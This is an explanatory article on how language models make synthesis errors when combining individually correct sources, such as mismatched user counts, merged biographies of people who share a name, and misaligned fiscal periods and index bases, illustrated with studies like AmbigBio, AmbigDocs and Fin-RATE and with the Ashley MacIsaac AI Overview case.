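# Errors of synthesis when language models merge several individually correct sources

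## What an error of synthesis is

Language models now answer many questions by combining several documents into one text. A synthesis error is a merged statement or impression that the sources together do not support, although each source is correct and the model copied its words or figures correctly. The statement may be false, or the sources may not show whether it is true. For example, the model may compare this year's figure with last year's when the two measure different things, average results from two unlike groups of patients, or attribute one John Smith's career to another. Human writers, including journalists and company press offices, make the same mistakes.

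### Counting ChatGPT's users

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at DevDay, the company's yearly developer conference, that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, 2025). A year later, OpenAI promised developers access to "our collective 1.2B weekly users" (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). In October 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that its chatbot app, Gemini, had passed 1 billion monthly users. A model given these three facts and asked to compare the two chatbots might well write that ChatGPT grew by half in a year to 1.2 billion users and leads Gemini, which has 1 billion.

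The sentence does not follow, although its arithmetic is correct (1.2 divided by 0.8 is 1.5). The 800 million figure is for ChatGPT, but the 1.2 billion figure is not tied to a product, and "collective" reads most naturally as a total for everything OpenAI offers, including its coding tool, Codex, and other products. If some of those people never open ChatGPT, then ChatGPT grew by less than half. The comparison with Gemini is also flawed, because it sets a weekly count against a monthly one. An app normally has more monthly users than weekly users, since someone who opens it once in a month counts as a monthly user but, in most weeks, not as a weekly one.

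Part of the comparison can still be made. Everyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week also uses it in the month around that week, so if ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, it has at least 1.2 billion monthly users and is probably ahead of Gemini. The ranking is uncertain because "passed 1 billion" is also only a minimum, and it assumes that Alphabet announced its billion soon after reaching it. The 200 million difference between the two figures doesn't measure the size of the lead, because one counts weekly users and the other counts monthly users.

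The claim about growth happens to be true. Rocha (2026), in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, a live blog for the Portuguese newspaper Observador, quoted Altman on the day of the conference as saying that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. In December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relaying a Bloomberg report, again gave more than 1.2 billion for ChatGPT itself. A writer who has either source may say that ChatGPT grew by about half. A model that wrote the same sentence from only the recap and the Tech.eu article still made a synthesis error, because a reader could not confirm the claim from those two citations, and the same habit of reading a company's total as a product's will produce a false figure elsewhere.

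### What the term leaves out

Researchers usually call mistakes like this "hallucinations", but they define the word in different ways. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, attribute the disagreement to researchers not stating what they treat as the truth. Those who study summarization check an output against the source document, while those who study question answering check it against facts about the world. The paper proposes that evaluators specify this reference and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. The evaluator then splits an output *y* into its set of claims *C(y)* and marks each claim true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is marked false.

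"ChatGPT grew by half" is unknown when checked against the recap and the Tech.eu article, and true when checked against the world. Neither result makes it a hallucination by this definition, though the older term *extrinsic* hallucination covers statements that a reader cannot verify from the source. Synthesis errors must be judged against the sources taken together, and a claim counts as an error if those sources don't support it.

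Two of Liu and colleagues' examples show related errors that can occur without a second document. A model with no documents that names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature, when the winner was Jon Fosse, has fabricated the answer. A model that reads that a company missed analysts' expectations, but writes that it exceeded them, has misread one source.

An error caused by a false source is harder to distinguish from a synthesis error, because the output can look exactly the same. In April 2025 Altman remarked that "something like 10% of the world uses our systems a lot", and Fortune (2025) turned this into approximately 800 million users. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own series, which Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* puts at 500 million weekly users at the end of March and 700 million in August. A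 model that combined Fortune's 800 million with the 800 million of October would report half a year without growth. It would have merged its two sources faithfully, but one of them contained a bad number. Fortune made the unsupported inference when it turned a loose share of humanity into a count of users, which shows how a synthesis error in one text can become a false source for the next.

An omission is an error of synthesis only when what remains suggests something the sources do not support. An account of Altman's 2025 speech that leaves out his figure for developers is incomplete, but it misleads nobody about ChatGPT's users.

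A number copied correctly but without its qualifier is an awkward case. In July 2026, as CTV News reported, OpenAI announced that "our models now reach more than one billion active users", without naming a product or a period. At the end of September, the Chinese portal 新浪网 (Sina), in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), compared ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users with "the 1 billion" of July, as if both figures counted the same thing. The article attributes the comparison to OpenAI, so the company may have dropped the qualifier itself. The resulting error was probably small, since The Information reported in a July 28 headline that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users.

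This is a misreading if the claim misstates a single source, and a synthesis error if the problem appears only when sources are combined. "ChatGPT had a billion weekly users in July" is a misreading because it goes beyond OpenAI's announcement, which is clear from that document alone. "OpenAI reported a billion users in July" is vague but true. It misleads only when a model compares it with a second figure, and that comparison is a synthesis error.

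### Unsupported claims and misleading wholes

Synthesis errors take two forms, and OpenAI's counts of paying ChatGPT subscribers illustrate both. OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers in February 2026 and more than 100 million in December. Faisal (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that the February figure covered only consumer plans, while the December figure also includes business plans.

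If a model writes that the number of paying subscribers doubled in nine months, it is making a derived claim, meaning one found in no single source and reached by comparing, calculating or inferring from several. A model that could not make such claims would be of little use for research, but this one lacks support because the two totals cover different groups. Adding the more than 9 million paying business users that DoNews reports for February raises the starting total to about 59 million. Growth from there to 100 million is roughly 70%, well short of doubling. Even that figure assumes that OpenAI counted business customers the same way both times, and Faisal notes that the company has not broken down the new total.

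Faisal's article contains another derived claim, that roughly one in twelve weekly users now pays. The division is correct, since 100 million subscribers over 1.2 billion weekly users is one in twelve, but it assumes that every subscriber used ChatGPT that week. Subscribers who didn't are counted in the 100 million but not in the 1.2 billion, so the true share of weekly users who pay could be lower.

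Suppose the model is more careful and writes only that OpenAI reported more than 50 million ChatGPT subscribers in February and more than 100 million in December. Both statements are true, and a reader can trace each to its source. But the passage is still misleading, because the reader will compare the figures and conclude that the number doubled. The writer can fairly be held responsible for that inference, since there is hardly any reason to put the two figures side by side except to compare them.

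Texts that mislead as a whole are harder to define and count than unsupported claims, because someone has to decide what impression a text leaves. The definition that Liu and colleagues propose covers them only if the person who lists the claims includes the implied claim. Their paper leaves that choice to whoever designs the evaluation.

### How models merge sources

The most direct method is to put the full text of every document in the model's input. The input then includes every qualifier, though a qualifier may be many pages away from the number it applies to.

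In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents fetched for the question and placed in its input. A search program typically splits a collection into passages, ranks them by how well they match the question, and gives the model the best few. A passage can easily be separated from the heading or footnote that explained what its figures cover. Context can also be lost within a single sentence. An OpenAI announcement described ChatGPT as the leader "in consumer AI" and ended the same sentence with "over 50 million subscribers". Keeping only the end drops the word "consumer", which shows why that figure should not be compared with December's.

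When the material is too long for one input, a system may summarize each document and then summarize the summaries. If the first round drops a qualifier, nothing in the input to the final round shows that it existed. Agents, which are models that search, open pages and take notes over many steps before writing, combine all of these methods. They also have a difficulty of their own, because they often take early notes before it is clear which figures they will later compare, and therefore which details to keep.

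Asking a model the same question several times often fails to expose errors of this kind, because the model can give the same wrong answer each time. One common test, semantic entropy, relies on wrong answers varying. It samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and computes −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If every answer falls in one group, the result is zero, which looks like certainty. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tried this on synthetic financial texts full of easily confused entities, by default with ten answers per question. Among the questions that models got wrong, 99% had all their answers in a single group. On a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, the share was 39%.

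The 99% may overstate how steady the wrong answers were. The grouping uses a similarity score with a fixed cut-off, so two answers that differ only in a name or a figure could end up in the same group. A finer measure of similarity separated right from wrong answers fairly well for GPT-5.4 (0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but no better than chance for the older GPT-4.1-mini. The texts also test only confusion between entities, which is one of several ways a merge can fail. Still, agreement between repeated answers is poor evidence that a model has kept similar entities apart.

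### Atomic facts and comparable figures

To examine a merged text, researchers often split it into atomic facts: short statements that carry one piece of information each, so that a checker can take each piece alone. The sentence about ChatGPT and Gemini yields about five:

- ChatGPT had 800 million users in October 2025.
- ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users.
- ChatGPT grew by half in a year.
- Gemini has 1 billion users.
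- ChatGPT leads Gemini.

The statements about October 2025 and about Gemini each have a source. The 1.2 billion figure also has one, but that source refers to a different product. The claims about growth and the lead are derived, and no single document contains either, so they are difficult to check claim by claim. Splitting the text into claims can also remove important qualifiers. Here the list omits "weekly" and "monthly", and without them the last statement looks like simple subtraction. Liu and colleagues warn of a similar loss when "X is likely true" becomes "X is true" in a list of claims.

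Before anyone adds, subtracts, averages or ranks figures, five things about them have to match:

- Entity: what the figure describes. OpenAI is not ChatGPT.
- Period: both the date and the length of time covered. A week in September 2026 differs from a week in October 2025, and it also differs from a month.
- Population: who or what falls inside the count, such as consumer subscribers alone or consumers and businesses together.
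- Unit: what one unit of the count stands for. People, accounts and business seats are different things, and a share of the world's population is not yet a number of users.
- Method: how somebody measured it, including what qualifies as "active" and how the counter removes duplicates.

The counting method is the condition that writers most easily miss, because announcements rarely describe it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that, according to OpenAI's own study, people with several accounts, devices or browser cookies can be counted more than once. If the method and the rate of duplication stayed the same from 2025 to 2026, this double counting hardly affects the growth rate. It affects a comparison with Gemini more, because Google may not remove duplicates in the same way.

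Figures may differ in the one respect being compared but must agree in the rest. A growth rate, for example, needs figures from two dates, and a ranking needs figures for two products, so the five conditions can't be applied literally. Where figures differ in other respects, a writer can sometimes adjust them, as with the 9 million business users, or settle for a bound, as when weekly users serve as a minimum for monthly users. To do either, the writer must first know all five properties of each figure, which a comparability table is meant to provide.

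## Deciding whether sources describe the same person or thing

Of the five properties that must match before two figures are combined, the entity comes first, because the other four hardly matter if the figures describe different people or companies. The same applies to facts stated in words. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a search for "When is ACL 2024?", which returns pages about both a music festival in Austin, Texas, and a conference on computational linguistics. A model that treats the two as one event will give the wrong dates for at least one of them.

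The same name can refer to several entities, as "Georgia" does to a country and a US state. An entity can also have several names, as with the rugby team called both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) call the first problem ambiguity and the second variability. Ambiguity is more dangerous for a writer who merges sources, because it can lead the writer to combine facts about separate things.

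### Merge, keep apart or leave open

A writer who finds the same name in two sources can merge the mentions, keep them apart, or say that the sources don't show whether they match. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a system that includes all three options and turns facts recalled by a language model into a large database. For each new mention, the system looks up the five existing entries with the most similar names. It gives the model the fact containing the mention and a short description of each entry, and the model picks one of the entries, "none of the above" or "unsure". For example, a new fact might list *Munich* as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric when the only Munich in the database is the capital of Bavaria. The model should answer "none of the above", and the system then creates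 a new entry for the 2005 film.

A wrong merge usually does more harm than a missed one. If the system misses a merge, it has two incomplete entries for one person, but each entry is still true and somebody can join them later. A wrong merge attributes facts to the wrong person, and it is hard to undo because, once the facts are combined, often nothing shows which person each one was about. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that a system has to separate entities with the same name as the facts come in, but can leave duplicates to be cleaned up later.

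How sure the writer should be before merging two mentions depends on how harmful a wrong merge would be compared with a missed one. Let *p* be the probability that the mentions refer to one entity, *W* the harm from a wrong merge and *M* the harm from a missed one. Merging has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W*, and keeping the mentions apart has an expected harm of *pM*, so merging is better only when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *M*). If a wrong merge is nine times as bad as a missed one, the writer needs to be more than 90% sure. The writer can also leave the question open, which makes the answer less useful to the reader but in prose often adds only a sentence.

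Missing a merge is sometimes worse than making a wrong one. A hospital that fails to join two records of one patient may overlook an allergy. Missed merges also inflate counts. When Hu and colleagues ran a simpler version of their system, which treated every different spelling as a different entity, it gave the Eurozone 365 members. The version that matched entities gave it 30, and the actual number was 21. In a biography, though, it is hard to think of a case where a missed merge is worse than a wrong one.

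### One life made from two

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has separate pages on a swimmer and an American football figure with that name. The model described one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Both dates match Wikipedia, but the birth date is the swimmer's and the death date is the football figure's, so a reader will conclude that the swimmer died in his early thirties.

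One common way to score such a text is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A program splits the text *y* into its set of atomic facts, *A*, and checks each one against a knowledge source *C*, here Wikipedia:

FActScore(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) · Σ 1[*C* supports *a*]

The sum runs over every fact *a* in *A*, and the bracket is 1 if *C* supports the fact and 0 if not. The Hanley biography scores 100% because each of its facts is supported by some Wikipedia page, and the formula doesn't require the same page to support them all. Other methods that check claims one at a time share this weakness.

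Chiang and Lee propose a stricter score, D-FActScore (the D is for "disambiguation"). The checker first sorts the facts into groups *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, putting two facts in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would take them to be about the same person. For each group the checker then finds the entity whose page supports the most facts, and uses only that page, *C*ᵢ, to verify the group:

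D-FActScore(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) · Σᵢ Σ 1[*C*ᵢ supports *a*]

Here the inner sum runs over the facts in group *A*ᵢ. For example, a shortened Hanley biography might contain three facts: he was a swimmer, was born in 1936, and died in 1970. All three seem to describe one man, so they form one group. The swimmer's page supports two of them and the other Hanley's page supports one, so the checker picks the swimmer. The biography scores 2/3, whereas FActScore gives it 3/3.

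D-FActScore still counts facts without regard to how serious they are. A biography that combined twenty correct facts about one man with another man's criminal conviction would score 95%.

### How often models mixed people up

To see how common such biographies are, Chiang and Lee built a dataset, AmbigBio, from 500 ambiguous names drawn at random from Wikipedia. On average, 4.6 people on Wikipedia share each name. For each name, a search program fetched five 100-word passages, which covered about 2.2 of those people. A model then had to write a biography from the passages alone. Chiang and Lee tested Llama-2-chat in two sizes, Vicuna-7b, Tulu-v2-13b and a March 2023 version of ChatGPT. They left page titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)" in the input, so the models had the information they needed to tell the people apart.

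Three freelance fact-checkers then went through 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models. The last two columns give averages per biography.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap in points | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

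Chiang and Lee summarize the gap between FActScore and D-FActScore as 8 to 16 points, but that range covers only the two open models, Llama and Tulu. Llama almost always wrote what looked like a biography of one person, but often combined facts about two people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. The choice of score also changes the ranking, since Llama is 2.9 points above Tulu on FActScore but 4.8 points below it on D-FActScore.

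Mixed identities may not account for the whole gap between FActScore and D-FActScore. For FActScore, annotators accepted support from any Wikipedia page, but for D-FActScore they accepted only the page of the person being described. A true statement about the right person would therefore also widen the gap if it appeared only in another article. This could explain part of ChatGPT's 6-point gap, since ChatGPT seems to have seldom merged two people, but it is a less likely explanation for Llama's 16-point gap.

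The researchers also tried to automate the stricter score, using GPT-3.5 to group the facts and ChatGPT to verify them. On the same 100 Llama biographies, the gap was 8.9 points with the automatic version, roughly half of what the human annotators found, but the three models ranked in the same order. Across all 500 names, the gap was barely smaller for the Llama model with 70 billion parameters (8.4 points) than for the one with 13 billion (8.6).

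### Questions with more than one right answer

Lee and colleagues studied the same confusion with short questions, and included places, buildings and organizations as well as people. Their benchmark, AmbigDocs, has 36,098 questions. Each comes with Wikipedia passages about different entities that share a name, and each passage gives a different answer. A complete response gives every answer and matches each one to its entity. The researchers sort incomplete responses into four types, which they illustrate with three judges called Day. The percentages below are for GPT-4, on a sample of 500 questions.

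| Type | Response to "What is the state where Judge Day was born?" | No examples in the prompt | Two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Names all three judges, each with his state | 39% | 59% |
| Partial | Names two of the judges, each with his state | 25% | 24% |
| No answer | Says that the passages do not give the information | 3% | 1% |
| Ambiguous | "Judge Day was born in Ohio." | 12% | 3% |
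| Merged | "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio." | 21% | 13% |

Lee and colleagues consider merged answers the most problematic kind. An ambiguous answer can be the best one if nearly everyone who asks has the same person in mind. Without examples in the prompt, all five models they tested gave merged answers between 19% and 23% of the time, although their shares of complete answers ranged from 7% for GPT-3.5 to 39% for GPT-4. Two worked examples helped GPT-4 a good deal but hardly changed how often the other models gave merged answers.

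The figures for merging are somewhat rough because a program sorted the responses by matching words and labelled as "merged" any that fit no other category. That includes a response that names one Judge Day properly and then adds a second birthplace without naming the person born there, though such a response misleads less than the sentence in the table.

The models could read individual passages well enough. GPT-4's responses contained 86% of the words in the correct answers when it got one relevant passage at a time, but 63% when it got the relevant passages together. Much of that drop comes from omission rather than merging, since a model that answers about only one Judge Day leaves out words from the other correct answers.

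### Newer models

The models in both studies date from 2023, so their error rates are out of date. More recently, Hu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models 100 matching questions, half about an entity already in the database and half about a new one. GPT-5.1 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini each got 99 right. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model, got 86. It failed on 10 of the 50 new entities, where the danger was a wrong merge, and on 4 of the 50 existing ones.

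The researchers also checked samples from the finished database by hand. Of 100 merges of mentions with the same name, 98 were right. The system was also right in all 100 sampled cases where it had kept mentions with the same name apart. The database holds 309 separate entries called "Faculty of Law", for example. The system did worse when it merged mentions with different names, getting 9 of 100 wrong. With samples of this size, the true rates could easily differ by a few points.

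Matching questions are easier than writing a biography because the prompt poses the identity question directly, describes each candidate and allows the answer "none". When a model summarizes five search results, it has to check without being asked whether they describe the same person. A 99% score on matching questions therefore can't be taken as the accuracy rate for merged texts. GPT-5.4, a later model, still gave some wrong answers on Pawar and colleagues' financial texts, which contain many similar entities.

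Some evidence suggests that even old models hold more information about identity than their writing shows. Sakata and colleagues examined the internal representations of five open models, which are the lists of numbers a model computes for each word at each layer. In Llama-2-7b, which belongs to the same family of models that produced the Hanley biography, the representations of the two Georgias are mixed together at the input and clearly separated by the eighth layer. On the researchers' scale, where 1 means perfect separation, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 to 0.87 between those two points. However, the researchers used the correct identities to pick out the most informative directions in the data, so the result shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it when writing. Together with the 99% figure, this result makes it plausible that asking a model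 "is this the same person?" before it merges sources would prevent many errors, though neither study tested this on finished texts.

### The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. Its leaders had read a Google AI Overview (the generated summary that often appears above search results) that falsely listed convictions for sexual assault and internet luring. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) traces the mistake to a summary that blended his biography with that of another man, apparently a resident of Newfoundland and Labrador. The First Nation apologized to MacIsaac.

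The better-sourced account is that the two men share only a surname. The Globe and Mail story describes the other man as having "the same last name", and The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) and National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) report the same. Futurism's *Fiddled With It*, which retells the Globe and Mail story, instead has "the same name".

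That makes the error worse than the one about Dick Hanley, since comparing first names should have been enough to prevent it. Google explained only in general terms that its features may "misinterpret web content or miss some context". My guess is that the error arose because news reports tend to give a full name once and then only the surname, so a passage cut from the middle of a court report may contain only "MacIsaac". The wording of a search can also lead the system to confuse the two men. Days after the cancellation, The Globe and Mail found that searching for the fiddler's name plus a town connected to the other man still produced a summary with a conviction for sexual assault.

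In February 2026, MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer who is not involved in the case, told National Post that it could set a precedent. Canadian law gives search engines a good deal of protection when they merely link to a defamatory page, but Winkler thinks a company that publishes its own summary would struggle to deny that it is the publisher. No court will decide the point in this case, because MacIsaac ended the suit on July 29 with a notice that gives no reason (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*).

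### Signs of a wrong merge

Dates are the quickest thing for a reviewer to check. Given an AmbigDocs question about when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate, Llama-2-7b answered that he served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. The passages describe two men, Joseph R. Grundy and Felix Grundy, who served a century apart. An age or sequence of events that is impossible for one person is close to proof that the answer has merged different people. Plausible dates are much weaker evidence. The false Dick Hanley's early death, for example, does little to reveal the error, because many real people die young.

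An implausible career is another sign that a biography may combine different people. In AmbigBio, one model described John Hemming as a historian and explorer of the Amazon who "went on to" study at Clapham Grammar School and took a degree in physics at Oxford. These facts came from three different men, and the text scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore. But real careers can look just as odd. The same collection has a biography of John Stewart, a Northern Irish politician who used to work in sales for a shoemaker, and all of it is about one man. An odd career is a reason to check the sources. So are linking words such as "again", "also" and "went on to", which a model may have added to connect two lives.

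When two facts fit together badly, the most direct check is to open their citations and see whom each page is about. This is easy on Wikipedia, where page titles often show which Dick Hanley is meant. On other sites, the reviewer has to compare full names, middle initials, birth dates, places and employers. A mismatch in birth date or first name should normally rule out a merge, unless a typing error or nickname could explain it.

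Agreement on a few details is weaker evidence, especially if the details are common. MacIsaac and the other man shared a surname and a connection to Atlantic Canada, as many people do. A reviewer should look for a source that links the two mentions. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student who has a LinkedIn profile and, on another site, a list of publications under the same name. If the profile links to a personal homepage and the homepage links to the publications, the profile and publications belong to the same person. If the reviewer finds no such link, the text should keep the two mentions separate or say that they may refer to different people.

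## Joining figures from different dates and periods

Once a writer knows that two figures describe the same company or country, the next step is to compare the periods they cover. Two correct figures can both be labeled "2020" but cover different months, and a model that reads only the label will miss the difference.

### Fiscal and calendar years

A fiscal year is the twelve months covered by a company's annual accounts, and it need not start in January. Even people who build tests for language models make mistakes over this. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains thousands of questions about US company filings, including one about how two companies described the effects of COVID-19 "for the year 2020". Veracyte, which sells medical tests, filed its report in February 2021, covering the calendar year 2020. Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, filed its report in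 May 2021, covering April 2020 to March 2021, which the company calls fiscal 2021.

According to the reference answer, Eagle described a potential harm, while Veracyte described one that had already happened. The dates may explain some of that contrast, since Eagle wrote three months after Veracyte and mentioned that infection rates had recently improved.

Before joining such figures, the writer should replace each year label with a start date and an end date. If the companies publish quarterly figures, the writer can often combine quarters so that both totals cover the same months. Eagle's revenue for calendar 2020, for example, is the last quarter of its fiscal 2020 plus the first three quarters of its fiscal 2021. Without quarterly figures, a three-month offset may be harmless for something that changes slowly, as long as the text gives both sets of dates. The writer should not compare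 the two years if something important happened in the months they don't share, such as the first months of the pandemic, which fall in Veracyte's year but not in Eagle's.

### Quarters, months and years

A writer can add totals such as revenue if the periods neither overlap nor leave a gap. US companies file quarterly reports for the first three quarters but not the fourth, which the annual report covers. Suppose a company's quarterly reports show revenue of $20 million, $22 million and $23 million, and its annual report shows $90 million. Fourth-quarter revenue was then $25 million. A model that adds up the quarterly reports gets $65 million for the year. If the previous year's total was $80 million, the model will report a 19% fall, although revenue rose by 12.5%.

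Adding quarterly figures together is wrong for amounts measured on a single date, such as debt or the number of employees. It is also wrong for counts of distinct people, because the same customer can be counted in all four quarters.

Growth rates need more care because their periods often overlap. The UK's Office for National Statistics, ONS (2026), reports that core consumer prices, which exclude energy, food, alcohol and tobacco, rose by 3.1% in the 12 months to January 2026 and by 3.2% in the 12 months to February. The two periods share eleven months, so adding the rates, or writing that prices rose by 3.1% and then by another 3.2%, would count those months twice. To calculate growth over a longer span, the writer needs rates for consecutive periods and has to multiply the growth factors. Two successive years of 3% growth give 1.03 × 1.03 = 1.0609, a rise of 6.09%.

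### First estimates and revisions

Statistical offices often publish an early estimate and revise it when more data arrive. Suppose an office first estimates a country's 2023 output at 500, then publishes a new release that raises this to 510 and gives 520 for 2024. A model that takes 500 from the old release and 520 from the new one will report growth of 4%, but the two figures in the new release give growth of about 2%.

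The safest rule is to take every figure from one release, normally the latest. This is fairly easy with companies, since an annual report usually shows the previous year's figures beside the current ones, restated if the accounting has changed. If the later release doesn't restate the earlier figure, the writer should not calculate a growth rate from the two. A text about the revision itself is an exception, because it has to compare an old figure with a new one.

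Corrections cause the same problem. On 18 February 2026 ONS replaced the January values of five specialized price indexes because it had built them from indexes linked twice instead of once. The headline inflation figures were unaffected. ONS keeps superseded versions online, so a model could still find either set of January values.

### Changed definitions within a series

A series can keep its name while its content changes, as when OpenAI's count of paying subscribers began to include business plans. Methods of measurement change too. UK inflation statistics began to include supermarket checkout data, covering about half of the grocery market, with the figures for February 2026. In a preview, the financial news service MNI (2026) called this probably the biggest uncertainty in that month's release. A reader who sees only the food inflation rates for January and February can't tell how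 much of any change came from prices and how much from the new data.

To join figures across a change in method, the writer needs at least one period with measurements from both methods. If the old method gives 200 for that period and the new method gives 220, the writer can multiply earlier figures by 1.1, assuming the ratio between the methods was the same in earlier years. That assumption gets weaker the further back the series goes. If no period has both measurements, the text should report the two stretches separately and mention the break.

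### Index numbers with different base years

An index number expresses a level, such as the price of a basket of goods, as a percentage of its level in a base year. Suppose a model finds these values for consumer prices in one country:

| Year | Index A (2015 = 100) | Index B (2020 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 108 | – |
| 2020 | 110 | 100 |
| 2023 | – | 115 |

If the model reads 108 and 115 as one series, it will report that prices rose by 6.5% between 2019 and 2023. But the 108 is a percentage of prices in 2015, and the 115 is a percentage of prices in 2020. To link the indexes, the writer needs a year that appears in both, here 2020, and uses it to convert B to A's scale:

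B in 2023 × (A in 2020 ÷ B in 2020) = 115 × (110 ÷ 100) = 126.5

The rise from 108 to 126.5 is 17.1%. Compounding the 1.9% rise in prices from 2019 to 2020 with the 15% rise from 2020 to 2023 gives the same answer, apart from rounding.

If A's value for 2020 were missing, a writer could not link the indexes. The sources would still support a rise of 15% since 2020, but would show nothing about the year before.

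The International Monetary Fund (IMF) advises statistical offices on joining real data from different periods. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, a chapter of an international manual on consumer price indexes (CPIs), gives an example in which an office surveys household spending in 2015 and spends 2016 choosing a new basket of goods. The office collects prices for both the old and new baskets throughout 2017, and the new index replaces the old one in January 2018. The office calculates the linking factor from the two indexes' averages for 2017.

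The IMF recommends a whole year of overlap between the old and new series for indexes that change base only occasionally. In a single month, seasonal goods may be missing or unusually expensive, and an odd value at the link would distort every comparison across it.

In that example the new index would be labelled "2017 = 100", although its weights (each item's share of spending) come from 2015. Statistical offices often combine periods like this on purpose. Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper* describes the index's weights as hybrid expenditures, whose prices and quantities come from different periods. This is sound if the office first adjusts the older figures. In the IMF's illustration, stew beef has a weight of 1.94 in 2015, and its price then rises by a factor of 2.31. The office multiplies the two to get 4.47, does the same for every other item, and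 scales the results to add up to 100 again. The IMF warns that this adjustment becomes unreliable when the classification, the products, the regions covered or the method change a lot at the same time.

Two indexes with the same base year may still not be comparable. In another of the IMF's illustrations, where 2015 = 100, the meat price index for December 2017 is 211.5 with the old basket and 225.8 with the new one, because the new basket weights the various meats differently. A model that compared an old-basket figure with a new-basket figure would report a price rise that came partly from the change of basket. Similarly, a shared year is not enough reason to link two indexes, since the arithmetic would work even for British food prices and French rents, where the result would be meaningless.

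### How well models answer questions across years

Jiang and colleagues built their questions from 2,472 filings that 43 companies made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2020 and 2025. The filings include annual and quarterly reports, announcements of major events and documents for shareholder meetings. The researchers cut them into passages averaging about 2,600 words. A language model drafted questions and answers, two models screened them, and people checked those that passed. There are 2,500 questions of each type:

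- Single-document questions need one passage and ask for a detail, a calculation or an interpretation.
- Cross-year questions follow one company through several years and need three passages on average.
- Cross-company questions compare companies in the same year and need 5.6 passages on average.

Seventeen models answered all the questions with the right passages in their input. Three separate language model runs then graded each answer against the reference answer. "Correct" answers cover every key point, and "incorrect" ones contradict the reference. The rest are incomplete, off topic or empty. The table gives percentages of all answers.

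| Model | Correct: single document | Correct: cross-year | Correct: cross-company | Incorrect: single document | Incorrect: cross-year | Incorrect: cross-company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0 | 43.5 | 43.6 | 15.4 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 15.2 | 23.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 | 19.7 | 13.5 | 17.6 | 31.3 | 31.6 |
| Fin-R1 (trained for finance) | 57.5 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 62.4 | 59.9 |
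| Average of all 17 models | 28.8 | 14.4 | 10.1 | 25.8 | 34.6 | 37.1 |

On average, accuracy was about 14 points lower on questions across years than on questions about single documents, and about 19 points lower on questions across companies. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.

GPT-5's share of correct answers didn't fall, but its share of incorrect answers rose from 15% to 24% on questions across years and 29% on questions across companies. Its accuracy held up only because fewer of its answers were incomplete. Web search probably doesn't explain this, since GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with search than without it. GPT-5 was also one of the three graders, which may have helped its scores, though it's not obvious why that would help more on the harder questions. Much stronger models have come out since.

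Bad merging alone can't explain the drop, because questions across years and companies also have longer inputs, which some models could barely process. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, gave an off-topic or empty answer to 61% of the cross-company questions.

The graders also labelled the cause of each failure, using ten error codes. On the cross-year questions, "time mismatch", which covers wrong years and quarters and confusion between annual and quarterly figures, made up 5.03%, more than on the other two question types. Invented trends, such as "steadily declining" when the evidence covers only some of the years, made up 8.43%. The most common problem, at 35.38%, was misunderstanding the question, often by summarizing each year instead of identifying a trend. These percentages appear to be shares of the errors, so they don't show how often answers contain a time mismatch.

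The 5% figure is probably too low. The graders saw the reference answer but not the filings, and their instructions defined a hallucination as information that contradicts the reference answer. A revenue number copied correctly from the wrong year's report contradicts the reference answer just as an invented one would, so a grader could easily have labelled it a hallucination.

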